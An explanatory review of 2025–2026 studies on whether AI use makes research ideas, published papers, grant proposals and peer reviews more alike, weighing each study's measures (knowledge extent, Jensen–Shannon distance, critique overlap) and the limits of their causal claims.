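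There are signs that newer models still explore narrowly. Li and colleagues' study, which appeared in September 2026, found the models' theories tightly clustered. Epoch AI tested agents on the board game Earthborne Rangers, in which players build a deck of cards before they start. A coarse count gives 32 types of deck, but each model used its most common type in at least half of its games, even when the agents were supposed to be exploring. Newer models showed no clear trend towards more variety. A board game is very different from laboratory research, but its rules and choices stay the same from one generation of models to the next, which makes the generations unusually easy to compare.

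In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two agents had a large budget and freedom to choose their own direction. Both gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and left more than half of the budget unspent. When criticized, they added caveats to their findings and kept going in the same direction.

Most of these experiments compare people working without AI with models working without people. Actual research usually mixes the two. In Liao and colleagues' study, for example, scientists asked ChatGPT to refine their own ideas. Ideas that start with different people may stay more varied than ideas that start with the model, unless the model's refinements make them alike.

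## Are published papers and grant proposals becoming more alike?

Published papers and grant proposals show what researchers produce when they use AI in their own way, outside an experiment. Grant proposals with more AI-written text resemble recently funded work more closely. The evidence that whole fields have narrowed since ChatGPT appeared is weaker, and some of it conflicts. This is partly because researchers rarely report who used AI or for what, so those studying its effects have to rely on clues such as a mention of AI in the abstract or a sudden increase in the use of the word "underscore".

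### Do papers that use AI cover less ground?

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues compared papers that use AI with papers that don't, drawing on 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a small language model to recognise AI research from titles and abstracts, and used it to identify 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who didn't and received 4.84 times more citations, but the AI papers as a group covered a narrower range of topics.

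Hao and colleagues call their measure of that ground knowledge extent. They turned each title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers, then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from a field. Averaging the embeddings in each batch gave its centre, *c*. The knowledge extent is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖*p* − *c*‖ for any paper *p* in the batch

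After 1,000 such draws per field, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

This measure depends on a single paper, so it reveals little about the others. A batch with 999 papers close together and one far away scores about as high as a batch that fills the whole space. Hao and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly the papers were spread, and AI papers were more concentrated by that measure too.

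Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study. But they compared AI papers with other papers, not science with and without AI. If 0.75% of papers cover a narrower range of topics than the rest, the other 99.25% still cover the same topics as before. AI narrows science only if AI papers replace more varied work that scientists would otherwise have done.

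Their other main result concerns follow-on engagement, which is how often papers that cite the same original paper also cite one another. Suppose five papers cite an original. They form ten pairs, and in each pair the later paper could cite the earlier one. If three do, engagement is 3/10, or 30%. With *n* citing papers and *k* citations among them:

follow-on engagement = *k* / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

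Engagement was 22% lower around AI papers, so in this example it would be about 23% instead of 30%. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" of researchers who work on the same popular problem but take little notice of one another.

A more encouraging explanation for the low engagement is that an idea may have spread to distant fields. Hao and colleagues also found that an AI paper and the papers citing it cover a 3.46% wider range of topics than a comparable non-AI paper and the papers citing it. A method for sorting images, for example, might attract both dermatologists and geologists, who have little reason to cite each other.

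Hao and colleagues also looked for duplicated work among papers that cite the same source. The closest pairs that did not cite each other were 76.51% closer together than the closest pairs that did. However, the sample contained about ten times as many pairs that did not cite each other, and the closest pair in a larger group tends to be closer anyway.

AI papers seem to be concentrated in topics with plenty of data. Hao and colleagues report in their supplement that topics whose papers mentioned "data" or "dataset" more often also had a larger share of AI papers. The correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 from 2023 onwards. Funding and earlier citations had almost no connection with AI's share. This fits the worry that research drifts towards topics that suit AI tools, though AI papers may themselves use the word "dataset" more, which would inflate the correlation.

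### Most of these papers did not use generative AI

The most common methods in the AI papers that Hao and colleagues studied include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to a few. Scientists were using both long before chatbots. The neural networks that came to dominate image recognition in the 2010s are also on the list. So are large language models, but they appear only late in the dataset, which starts in 1980.

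Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the 4.8 million papers published from 2023 onwards. AI papers again covered a narrower range of topics and had less follow-on engagement. They call this analysis preliminary because it includes fewer papers and citations have had less time to build up.

Even the recent papers are weak evidence of how ChatGPT affects research. A geologist who gets an idea from a chatbot and doesn't mention it counts as a non-user. A medical paper that tests ChatGPT on exam questions would probably count as AI research, even if its authors did all the work by hand. The comparison therefore mainly covers AI as a declared method or subject, and misses much of the everyday use that scientists report in surveys.

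### Would any shared method look narrow?

Hao and colleagues used the words in papers' titles and abstracts both to identify AI papers and to measure how alike those papers were. Papers that all mention neural networks will measure as more alike for that reason alone.

A simplified example shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI papers and other papers study an equally wide range of subjects, so the farthest paper in each group is 10 units from the centre. The other papers also use varied methods, which adds 3 units at right angles to the spread of subjects. The AI papers' methods all sound alike, so they add nothing in that direction.

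extent of other papers = √(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.44

extent of AI papers = √(10² + 0²) = 10

The AI papers' extent is about 4% smaller. Their subjects are just as varied, and the gap comes entirely from the methods.

 The distances are made up, but a gap of 4.63% is small enough that shared vocabulary could explain all of it.

Hao and colleagues tested their result with another distance formula, a second database, compressed embeddings and groups of topics with similar funding or data. The result held each time, but none of these checks removes the AI terms from the abstracts. A good test would be whether papers that share some other technique look narrow too. Hao and colleagues used nanotechnology papers as a comparison for citations, but not for knowledge extent.

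The objection does not affect the result on engagement, which comes from citations rather than embeddings. It also does not prove that AI papers are varied. If their embeddings are close because the papers share a method, the papers are still alike, in method rather than topic.

### Have null results become rarer since ChatGPT?

Bao and colleagues, whose survey found that AI models rarely propose null hypotheses, also looked for a shortage of null findings in 38.9 million medical and social science papers from 2010 to 2025. A program checked every sentence of each abstract for a claim of no effect, no relationship or no difference. On average, 74% of medical abstracts and 77% of social science abstracts contained no such claim.

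That share had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, perhaps because of campaigns for more open and reliable science. It then rose sharply in both fields, and more in medicine, where AI use is more common.

Leaving out null results distorts the published evidence. Suppose a drug does nothing, but chance makes 50 of 100 small trials lean slightly in its favour. If the other 50 go unreported, readers see 50 trials that favour the drug and none that don't. Bao and colleagues simulated a version of this problem, in which a field's net knowledge scored 0.47 when null results were suppressed and 0.76 when they weren't. They chose the settings themselves and present the simulation only to show that such harm is possible.

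The real trend could have a less worrying cause. A null result that is missing from the abstract may still be in the paper. An LLM that polishes an abstract might also turn "had no effect" into a phrase that the program doesn't detect. Having an LLM rewrite abstracts from before 2022 and then counting the null claims again would show how much this rewording affects the count.

Bao and colleagues also measured how widely each field's papers spread in embedding space, using their average distance from the field's centre instead of the distance to the farthest paper. After LLMs arrived, medicine first expanded and then contracted. Its centre also moved away from its 2010 position faster than before, but a field can move to new subjects without becoming narrower.

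### Full texts show less change

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to see whether trends changed course after 2022. Wording clearly did, with 796 of 14,484 common words becoming markedly more frequent, including "underscore" and "establish". "Delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025.

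To measure topics, Bekkerman and colleagues counted the scientific terms in each paper and compared randomly chosen pairs. If *p* and *q* are the shares of each term in two papers, and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, then the Jensen–Shannon distance between the papers is:

distance = √[½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)]

The distance between two papers is 0 if they use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. If one paper divides its terms equally between "sleep" and "memory" and another between "sleep" and "phone", the distance is 0.71. A field's topic diversity in a given year is the average distance over 100,000 pairs of papers.

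The table shows how fast topic diversity changed each year, in thousandths. A minus sign means that papers were becoming more alike.

| Field | Yearly change, 2015–2022 | Yearly change after 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 |

Mathematics and physics barely changed. Computer science was converging well before ChatGPT, and has done so more slowly since.

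The figures for health and life sciences leave out 105 stock phrases, such as "creative commons" and "conflict of interest". With those phrases included, both fields appeared to converge much faster after 2022. Most of that convergence came from journals asking for the same standard statements about licences, ethics and authors' roles, which are unrelated to what the researchers studied.

A small decline remains in health sciences, which Bekkerman and colleagues attribute to stock phrases they missed. That may be right, but their evidence doesn't rule out a real narrowing. A Bayesian test favoured a faster decline by about seven to one, though this evidence disappeared when they left out 2025, one of only three years of data after 2022. The list of stock phrases also includes "study design" and "statistical analysis", so deleting them could hide some real convergence in methods.

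### Why the two studies can disagree about medicine

The two studies measured different texts. Bao and colleagues looked at medical papers in general, while Bekkerman and colleagues used about 890,000 open-access papers in health sciences. An abstract mostly summarizes the findings, whereas a full text also contains methods, references and administrative text. Standard licence statements can make full texts look alike, but they don't explain well why abstracts would become more alike, because abstracts seldom contain them.

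The measures also respond to different changes. Two randomly chosen papers share so few terms that their Jensen–Shannon distance is usually close to 1. A paper on insomnia and one on night waking that use different vocabulary would be almost as far apart by this measure, but close together in an embedding. Bekkerman and colleagues could therefore miss a drift towards related subjects. Embeddings could make papers on different subjects look similar because their abstracts are written in a similar way.

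The two teams' numbers may conflict less than their conclusions. Both teams found some sign of late narrowing in medicine, but Bekkerman and colleagues judged theirs too small and uncertain to count as a lasting change. They also did not count null findings, and medical researchers could report fewer of those while still studying all the same topics.

### When AI is the subject

Papers have most clearly grown more alike in computer science, but much of this seems to be because AI became a popular topic. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.18 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took ten keywords from each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords dominate. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 for decades, began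 to rise in 2017 and reached 0.33 within eight years.

In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. Between 2017 and 2025, AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55%. The chance that two randomly chosen papers are both about AI therefore rose from 16% (0.4 × 0.4) to at least 30% (0.55 × 0.55). This shift alone would make the average paper look more like the others, even if nobody in AI, computer systems or theory had changed how they worked.

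Lu and colleagues also counted 918,862 switches by researchers between these branches, 54% of them into AI. A researcher who switches to studying LLMs adds to the concentration even if they never ask one for help, while someone who asks Claude for ideas about sorting algorithms adds to it only if Claude gives many other people the same ideas.

Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology after the arrival of cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, so scientists also crowd around breakthroughs other than AI. Lu and colleagues worry that such crowding uses up the variety that the next breakthrough would come from, but they say the period since 2022 is too short to establish this for LLMs.

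### Grant proposals move towards what funders already support

A grant proposal describes research before anyone has done it, so it could reveal narrowing sooner than a published paper. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied two large American funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used about 5,700 confidential proposals from 2021 to 2025, including rejected ones, provided by two universities, and the public summaries of 131,000 awards.

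They detected AI use from the mix of words in each abstract. To get human and AI versions of the same material, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT. Suppose "underscore" appears in 1% of the human sentences and 11% of the rewritten ones. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a new batch of proposals, then about 20% of all sentences in the batch probably involved AI, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. The real method combines evidence from many words.

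The estimated share of AI-modified sentences began to rise sharply in 2023. Grants fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another with signs of it in roughly 10–15% of sentences. This method can't detect AI use when a scientist takes an idea from a chatbot but writes the proposal alone. Since July 2025, NIH has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work, which gives applicants a reason to edit out signs of AI.

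Qian and colleagues then measured how distinctive each abstract was. They calculated its average distance in embedding space from everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked abstracts from the same year by this distance. They also compared grants held by the same scientist, so differences between cautious and adventurous scientists could not produce the result.

The table compares grants at the 25th and 75th percentiles of AI use.

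| What changed with more AI use | NSF | NIH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 5 percentile points lower | About 4 percentile points lower |
| Chance of winning a grant | No clear difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers published from the grant | No clear difference | About 5% more |

A drop of five percentile points would move a project in the middle of a ranking of 100 down about five places. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reported that AI had led to ideas that "often replicate prior projects", but a five-place drop is far short of replication, and Qian and colleagues say they found a correlation, not a cause.

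They did rule out the possibility that polishing the language is enough to make a proposal look conventional. The 2021 abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals. This makes their evidence of similar topics stronger than Hao and colleagues'. Scientists did not move further from their own earlier proposals when they used more AI. They seem to have stayed in their areas but chosen, or described, projects closer to what the agency already liked.

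Nobody knows why the two agencies differ. Qian and colleagues speculate that NIH reviewers give more credit to safe projects that will reliably produce papers, and that LLMs help applicants present their work that way. The difference remained when they compared only publications from biomedical grants, so the mix of fields is probably not the whole explanation. The result on winning grants is less certain for NSF, because the universities supplied only 1,600 NSF proposals, compared with 4,100 for NIH.

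At NIH, the combination of less distinctive projects and more success could reinforce itself, because next year's applicants and later models will learn partly from the projects that win this year. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), Wang, one of Qian's co-authors, asks whether this will make future research less adventurous. Their study can't yet show whether it will, because it ranks grants within each year, so the average rank stays at 50 even if every proposal becomes more conventional.

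### More papers and denser prose

The 5% increase in papers from NIH grants came mostly from papers that were not highly cited, and it is modest compared with the increase in preprints. According to Qian and colleagues, *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that output on the main preprint servers rose sharply as LLMs spread. Grants pay for experiments and fieldwork, which LLMs can't speed up much, so Qian and colleagues suggest that AI has so far sped up writing more than research. If so, AI may change the style of papers well before it changes their topics.

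Kusumegi and colleagues reported that manuscripts with more AI involvement also tend to be harder to read, and Qian and colleagues found the same pattern in grant proposals. Bekkerman and colleagues cite Kusumegi and colleagues for a link between AI-written text and less rigorous research. In Bekkerman and colleagues' own data, scientific terms became denser in all five fields, continuing a trend from before ChatGPT. They take this as a sign that AI has not diluted scientific writing, but a paper can be full of technical terms and still be wrong. If AI gives weak and strong papers the same dense style, reviewers will be less able to judge from the writing how careful the researchers were.

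### What these comparisons can show about cause

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can confuse the effect of AI with existing differences between the two groups. In Hao and colleagues' career data, scientists who used AI received 4.84 times more citations a year than those who didn't. But when Hao and colleagues matched scientists who adopted AI in their third year with others who had similar citations up to then, the gap in the tenth year was only 24%. The two figures cover different groups and career stages, but much of the original gap probably existed because successful scientists were more likely to take up AI. The 4.63% gap in knowledge extent could also shrink if researchers compared the same scientists' topics before and after they adopted AI.

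Comparing years avoids that problem but has others. ChatGPT appeared while science was still recovering from the pandemic, and Bekkerman and colleagues think the pandemic, not AI, explains a jump in biomedical papers in 2023. Bao and colleagues attribute the loss of null results to LLMs because the timing fits and because medicine, which uses more AI than social science, changed more. But they compared only those two fields, so anything else that affected medicine more after 2022 could produce the same pattern.

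Qian and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of AI, because they compare work by the same scientist. But one scientist's projects can differ in ways that affect both AI use and distinctiveness. Someone with two proposals due in the same month might write the risky one without AI and let ChatGPT draft the routine one. The routine proposal would then show more AI use and be less distinctive, even though AI didn't influence the choice of topic.

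A randomised trial could solve this by choosing at random who gets an AI tool, but its results could still be misleading about the effect on a whole field. Suppose 100 scientists work on ten topics, with ten people on each. Two people from each topic receive the tool, and all 20 move to the same two topics, where data are plentiful. If the other 80 spread evenly over the remaining eight topics, every topic still has ten people. The trial would show AI users narrowing from ten topics to two, even though the field covered all ten as evenly as before. If the 80 followed the AI users instead, the trial might show almost no difference between the groups, even though eight topics had been abandoned.

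## Do AI-written reviews repeat the same criticisms?

Journals and conferences usually ask two or more researchers to review each paper, because one person rarely notices everything. Suppose a journal receives the paper that predicts from pharmacy records which patients will stop taking their blood-pressure tablets. A statistician points out that a late second prescription is a sign of stopping, not a cause. A pharmacist points out that some patients collect the tablets but don't take them. If both had made the statistician's point, the editor would have learned almost nothing from the second review, and nobody would have raised the problem the pharmacist noticed.

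Human reviewers of the same paper tend to raise different criticisms. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) cites a 1990 study by Fiske and Fogg in which two reviewers of the same paper usually had no criticism in common. The drawback is that whether a paper is accepted depends on who reviews it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, two committees separately reviewed about 10% of the submissions, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If reviewers thought more alike, their decisions would be more consistent, but authors would hear about fewer problems.

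### Are AI reviews more alike?

In computer science, leading conferences review full papers and can carry as much prestige as journals. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, let reviewers use LLMs for its 2026 edition. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review for that edition. Software that detects AI-written text had labelled 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues turned every review into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity between reviews of different papers. They also had AI agents based on GPT-5.1 and Claude write new reviews of 60 of the papers.

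| Average similarity between reviews | AI-generated | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real reviews, different papers | 0.486 | 0.467 |
| Simulated reviews, different papers | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) | 0.470 |
| Simulated reviews, same paper | 0.882 | 0.811 |

The real AI reviews were only slightly more alike than the rest, while the simulated ones were much more alike than human reviews. The first and last rows are hard to compare because reviews of the same paper all describe the same method and results, so even human reviews score 0.811 in the last row. The middle row is a fairer comparison with the first, since both use reviews of different papers. The gap for simulated reviews is still roughly four to nine times as large as the gap for real ones.

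Part of the reason is probably that each cross-paper simulation compared one model with itself, in the same set-up every time. Real reviewers choose their own models and prompts, and some paste in their own notes. The comparison group in the first row also included reviews that people had written with AI help, and perhaps some AI reviews that the detector missed, which would make the two groups look more alike. The simulation is therefore a better guide to what would happen if a conference gave all its papers to one AI reviewer than to what happens when thousands of people each pick their own tool.

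Some of the similarity comes from stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrase in the real ICLR reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Boilerplate in the summaries doesn't explain all of the similarity, because the gap between AI and human reviews of the same paper grew from 1.47 to 1.93 standard deviations when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions sections. But embeddings can't distinguish reviews that raise the same problem from reviews that merely discuss similar things in similar words.

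### Counting shared criticisms

Gusev compared the criticisms themselves. An LLM, GPT-6 Luna, listed the problems that each review raised, then grouped the ones that described the same problem with the same part of the paper. Gusev's measure is critique overlap:

critique overlap = problems that both reviews raise / problems in the review that raises fewer

Suppose the statistician lists four problems with the pharmacy paper and the pharmacist lists six. The only problem on both lists is that the records come from a single city, so the overlap is one of the statistician's four, or 25%. If the pharmacist had instead listed 40 problems, including all four of the statistician's, the overlap would be 100%, even though the statistician had missed 36 of them. It therefore helps to count new problems as well.

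At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 one, whose reviews are already public. Gusev also counted the problems raised in sets of three reviews of the same paper.

| Average at ICLR | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems per review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| Different problems across three reviews | 19.92 | 18.98 |
| New problems that a third review adds | 6.12 | 5.46 |

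Three reviews with 7.31 problems each contain about 21.9 in total. Since 19.0 of these were different, about three were repeats, compared with fewer than two a year earlier. The lists must have become more alike, because reviewers were not writing shorter ones. But about three-quarters of the problems in a third review were new in 2027, down from 85%, so a third reviewer is still well worth having.

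Overlap also rose at NeurIPS in 2025 and at ICML, a third machine-learning conference, in 2026. Among the journals, it rose most at F1000 and PLOS. The long-term trend at ICLR is less clear, because Gusev's samples from before 2026 contain final reviews, while the 2026 and 2027 samples both come from the earlier discussion phase. The 2027 figure could change by the time the discussion ends.

An LLM judged whether reviews had become repetitive, and its judgments could be wrong. Repeating the whole procedure with three other models on a smaller sample gave rises of 7.9 to 9.6 points, compared with 7.0 for GPT-6 Luna on that sample, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain the result. However, Gusev checked only the lists of problems against human work, not the grouping, so all four models could share an error in how they grouped the problems.

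### How much of the rise comes from AI?

Some papers have one glaring flaw that every reviewer will mention, so Gusev compared different pairs of reviews of the same paper to keep such papers from distorting the results. The detector MELD flagged reviews that an LLM had probably written or edited. In 2024–2025, two flagged ICLR reviews overlapped by 3.0 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. In 2026–2027, the gap was 4.5 points. Across five journal sources it was 5.4 points, though at two of them, BMC Medicine and SciPost, the difference could be due to chance.

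A shared style might make two criticisms easier to match even if the reviewers thought of them separately. Gusev tested this by having GPT-6 Luna rework pairs of human reviews from before 2023 while keeping their points. Polishing the language raised overlap by 0.5 points and rewriting each review from an outline raised it by 0.9, so style can explain only part of the gap.

The detector could also be picking out people who make predictable criticisms with or without AI. Such people were reviewing before ChatGPT too, so Gusev took ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023 and flagged the 45% with the highest detector scores. Pairs of flagged reviews overlapped less than pairs of other reviews from 2020 to 2022, and only 0.2 points more in 2023. A high score alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the gap.

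But MELD also flagged 39.5% of the human reviews that GPT-6 Luna had only polished. The flagged group therefore probably includes both reviewers who used a model to fix their English and reviewers who asked one what was wrong with the paper. If only the second use leads to repetition, the gap for those reviewers would be larger than 4.5 points.

Overlap between unflagged ICLR reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. If overlap had risen by the same amount for every pair of reviews, the overall increase would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. The other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews, though Gusev calls this an accounting exercise, not an estimate of AI's effect.

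Nobody knows what caused the rise among unflagged reviews. Some reviewers may have taken their criticisms from a chatbot but written them up themselves, which detectors miss. The papers might also have changed. If many authors use the same tools and make the same mistakes, careful human reviewers will repeat each other too.

AI may be supplying reviewers' criticisms and not just their wording. Gusev cites a study by Ghosh and colleagues in which LLM reviewers took more than half of the weaknesses they raised from papers' appendices, which busy people often skip. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of weaknesses that came from appendices rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. Reading appendices is good, but if every reviewer's chatbot reads the same appendix, the reviewers will tend to find the same faults in it.

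### What one AI reviewer can add

AI reviews can also raise points that people miss. Kim, Yoon and colleagues collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with their official human reviews, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the original manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms, so the comparison didn't depend on whether the reviewers' overall verdicts agreed.

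About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists judged 81.8% of these unmatched criticisms correct, close to the 84.4% for AI criticisms that people had also made, but rated fewer of the unmatched ones as highly significant. In one case, GPT-5.2 opened the computer code that came with a quantum physics paper and found that the paper did not make clear which version of its central formula the authors had used. None of the other reviewers had checked. The scientist who assessed this review said they don't regularly read code, because it takes so long.

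Kim, Yoon and colleagues then measured how often reviewers repeated each other. They paired a criticism from one review with a criticism from another review of the same paper, and checked whether the two made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. The criticisms matched in 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers, 5.1% of pairs from a human and an AI model, and 20.9% of pairs from two different AI models.

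The sixfold difference between AI pairs and human pairs is partly due to the length of the reviews. The models could make at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while people averaged 8.8. If two reviews with eight criticisms each share two, 3% of the 64 possible pairs of criticisms match. If two reviews with four criticisms each share one, 6% of the 16 possible pairs match, although the reviewers share a quarter of their criticisms in both cases. Length could therefore roughly double the figure for AI models, but it can't easily multiply it by six. The limit may also have encouraged the models to pick the most obvious problems, which would make them overlap more.

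An editor with three human reviewers could therefore replace one of them with an AI model and lose very little variety, but replacing all three would be a much bigger change. One AI reviewer made about 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer made, about the same share as another human did. If three models each had an independent 27% chance of making any given criticism, together they would make 61% of them (1 − 0.73³), but they actually made 46%. Three people might not reach 61% either, because some human criticisms may be hard for anyone else to think of, but repetition between the models probably explains part of the shortfall.

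The three models did better at finding the parts of a paper that worried people, and identified 83% of them. An author with an AI panel would get comments on most of the same figures and methods, but the criticisms would often be different.

Adding one AI reviewer to every paper could still make reviewing more uniform across a field. The AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers (King and Worthington, 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*). This gives each paper a reviewer that differs from the others, but if the system tends to suggest a certain kind of extra test, thousands of teams will get the same suggestion. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews more often suggested further experiments or analyses, while people more often asked for clarification or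 changes to the text.

### Can AI panels become more varied?

Most direct comparisons find that AI reviews vary less than human ones. Gusev, Hou and colleagues found in *Do AI reviewers converge?* (2026) that LLM-generated reviews resembled one another more than human reviews did. For assessments of published research, *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) found that LLMs' reports differed very little, whether they came from one model or several, while people's reports were more specific and more varied.

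Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and awareness of context. The finding is compatible with the *Nature* results, because a reviewer with a narrower range can still notice something that nobody else did. The systems also differed, as the agents in the *Nature* study could open code and search the web, which gave them more material for original criticisms.

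How much AI-written reviews repeat the same criticisms seems to depend heavily on the system's design. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports a diversity score of 0.43 for human committees and only about 0.01 to 0.02 for models fine-tuned to write reviews. Other AI systems scored up to 0.25. ScholarPeer itself, in which several agents search for related work and question the paper, reached 0.31. Its developers suggest that repeated runs explore the literature differently, much as reviewers with different expertise would.

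A simpler remedy is to remove repeated criticisms and ask for new ones to replace them. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (Parsa and Rezaei, 2026) tested this on ten ICLR papers. When asked for criticisms in separate attempts, an LLM found 44.9% of the issues that the real reviewers had raised. Replacing the duplicates raised this to 78.7% but took 3.6 times as many requests. The model could evidently produce many of the less obvious criticisms but tended to repeat the obvious ones first.

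When a list of criticisms is long, somebody has to decide which ones deserve attention. In another test, Parsa and Rezaei had a pool of 256 candidate criticisms for each paper. A selector given the real reviews could cut this to 32 without losing any coverage, weighted by seriousness. Selectors given only the paper kept just 40–44% of that coverage. Length can also make an AI reviewer look broader than it is. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found a median of 36 concerns in GPT's reviews and 11 in people's. GPT's reviews covered more of the human concerns, but adjusting for length removed most of this advantage.

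Developers could also make the problem worse by training new AI reviewers on old AI reviews. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that this made ratings more concentrated and reviews of the same paper more alike in meaning. The experiments covered only two rounds of training with one family of models, and the embeddings used to measure similarity may partly reflect style. But developers do train on the reviews that conferences publish, and AI writes a growing share of those.

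### Similar criticisms, different verdicts

AI models do not always reach the same decision. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four current LLMs review 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all 200. If an editor used a single AI reviewer, an author's chances would depend heavily on which model it was.

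Models that differ in severity can still converge on which papers are better. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, GPT gave papers an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, but their scores had a correlation of 0.49. The correlation between AI and human scores was only 0.15. Using both models as reviewers may therefore add less of a second opinion than the gap between their average scores suggests.

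Hamroun's other result is better evidence that the models differ in what they detect. When each article contained one deliberate flaw in its methods or statistics, the models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. But these rates don't measure how much the models complement each other. If the weakest model found only flaws that the strongest also found, adding it to the panel would catch no additional flaws.

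### What happened when a conference randomised its rules

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a large randomised trial of rules on AI use, run by the organisers of ICML 2026. One rule banned reviewers from using LLMs at all. The other let them use LLMs to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to find strengths and weaknesses or draft reviews. Of the papers whose authors would accept either rule, the organisers moved a random 10% to the ban.

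| Outcome | LLMs banned | Limited use allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The choice of rule made almost no difference to scores or decisions, though reviews were about 7% longer where reviewers could use LLMs. In a second comparison, reviewers were randomly assigned to one of the rules. Scores again differed very little between the two groups on the 940 papers that had reviewers from both.

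In an anonymous survey afterwards, many reviewers admitted breaking the rules. Of those under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM. Of those under the permissive rule, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the rule prohibited. The organisers had hidden instructions in papers under the ban to catch reviewers who uploaded the papers to a chatbot, but this flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews.

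Rule-breaking makes the two groups more alike, so any effect of LLM use looks smaller than it is. Suppose that using an LLM raises a reviewer's score by 0.3 points. With perfect obedience under the ban and universal use under the other rule, the trial would find the full 0.3. With the rates from the survey, it would find about 0.21:

0.3 × (0.915 − 0.225) ≈ 0.21

A detector found a much smaller difference between the groups. In a sample of reviews, it classified as human-written 48.2% of those by people randomly assigned to the ban and 35.4% of those by people assigned to the permissive rule. If this 12.8-percentage-point difference is the relevant one, the same 0.3-point effect would appear as only 0.04 points. That would be too small to distinguish from zero in the comparison of reviewers, which had a margin of error of about 0.07 points either way.

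The survey counts a reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain an equation as an LLM user, while the detector checks only the text of the review. The survey also relied on volunteers. The trial is therefore good evidence of what happens when a conference adopts one of these rules, but much weaker evidence of how LLM use affects a review.

Even if everyone had obeyed the rules, average scores would also be a poor guide to whether reviews repeat the same criticisms. Two reviewers who both give a paper 3 produce the same average as one who gives it 2 and another who gives it 4. If the permissive rule had made reviewers' scores agree more closely, papers' average scores should have spread out more, because differences between reviewers would no longer cancel out. The standard deviation of those averages was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the permissive rule, so there is no sign of closer agreement.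 Reviewers can also give the same score for different reasons, and Kim, Deng and colleagues did not count shared criticisms.

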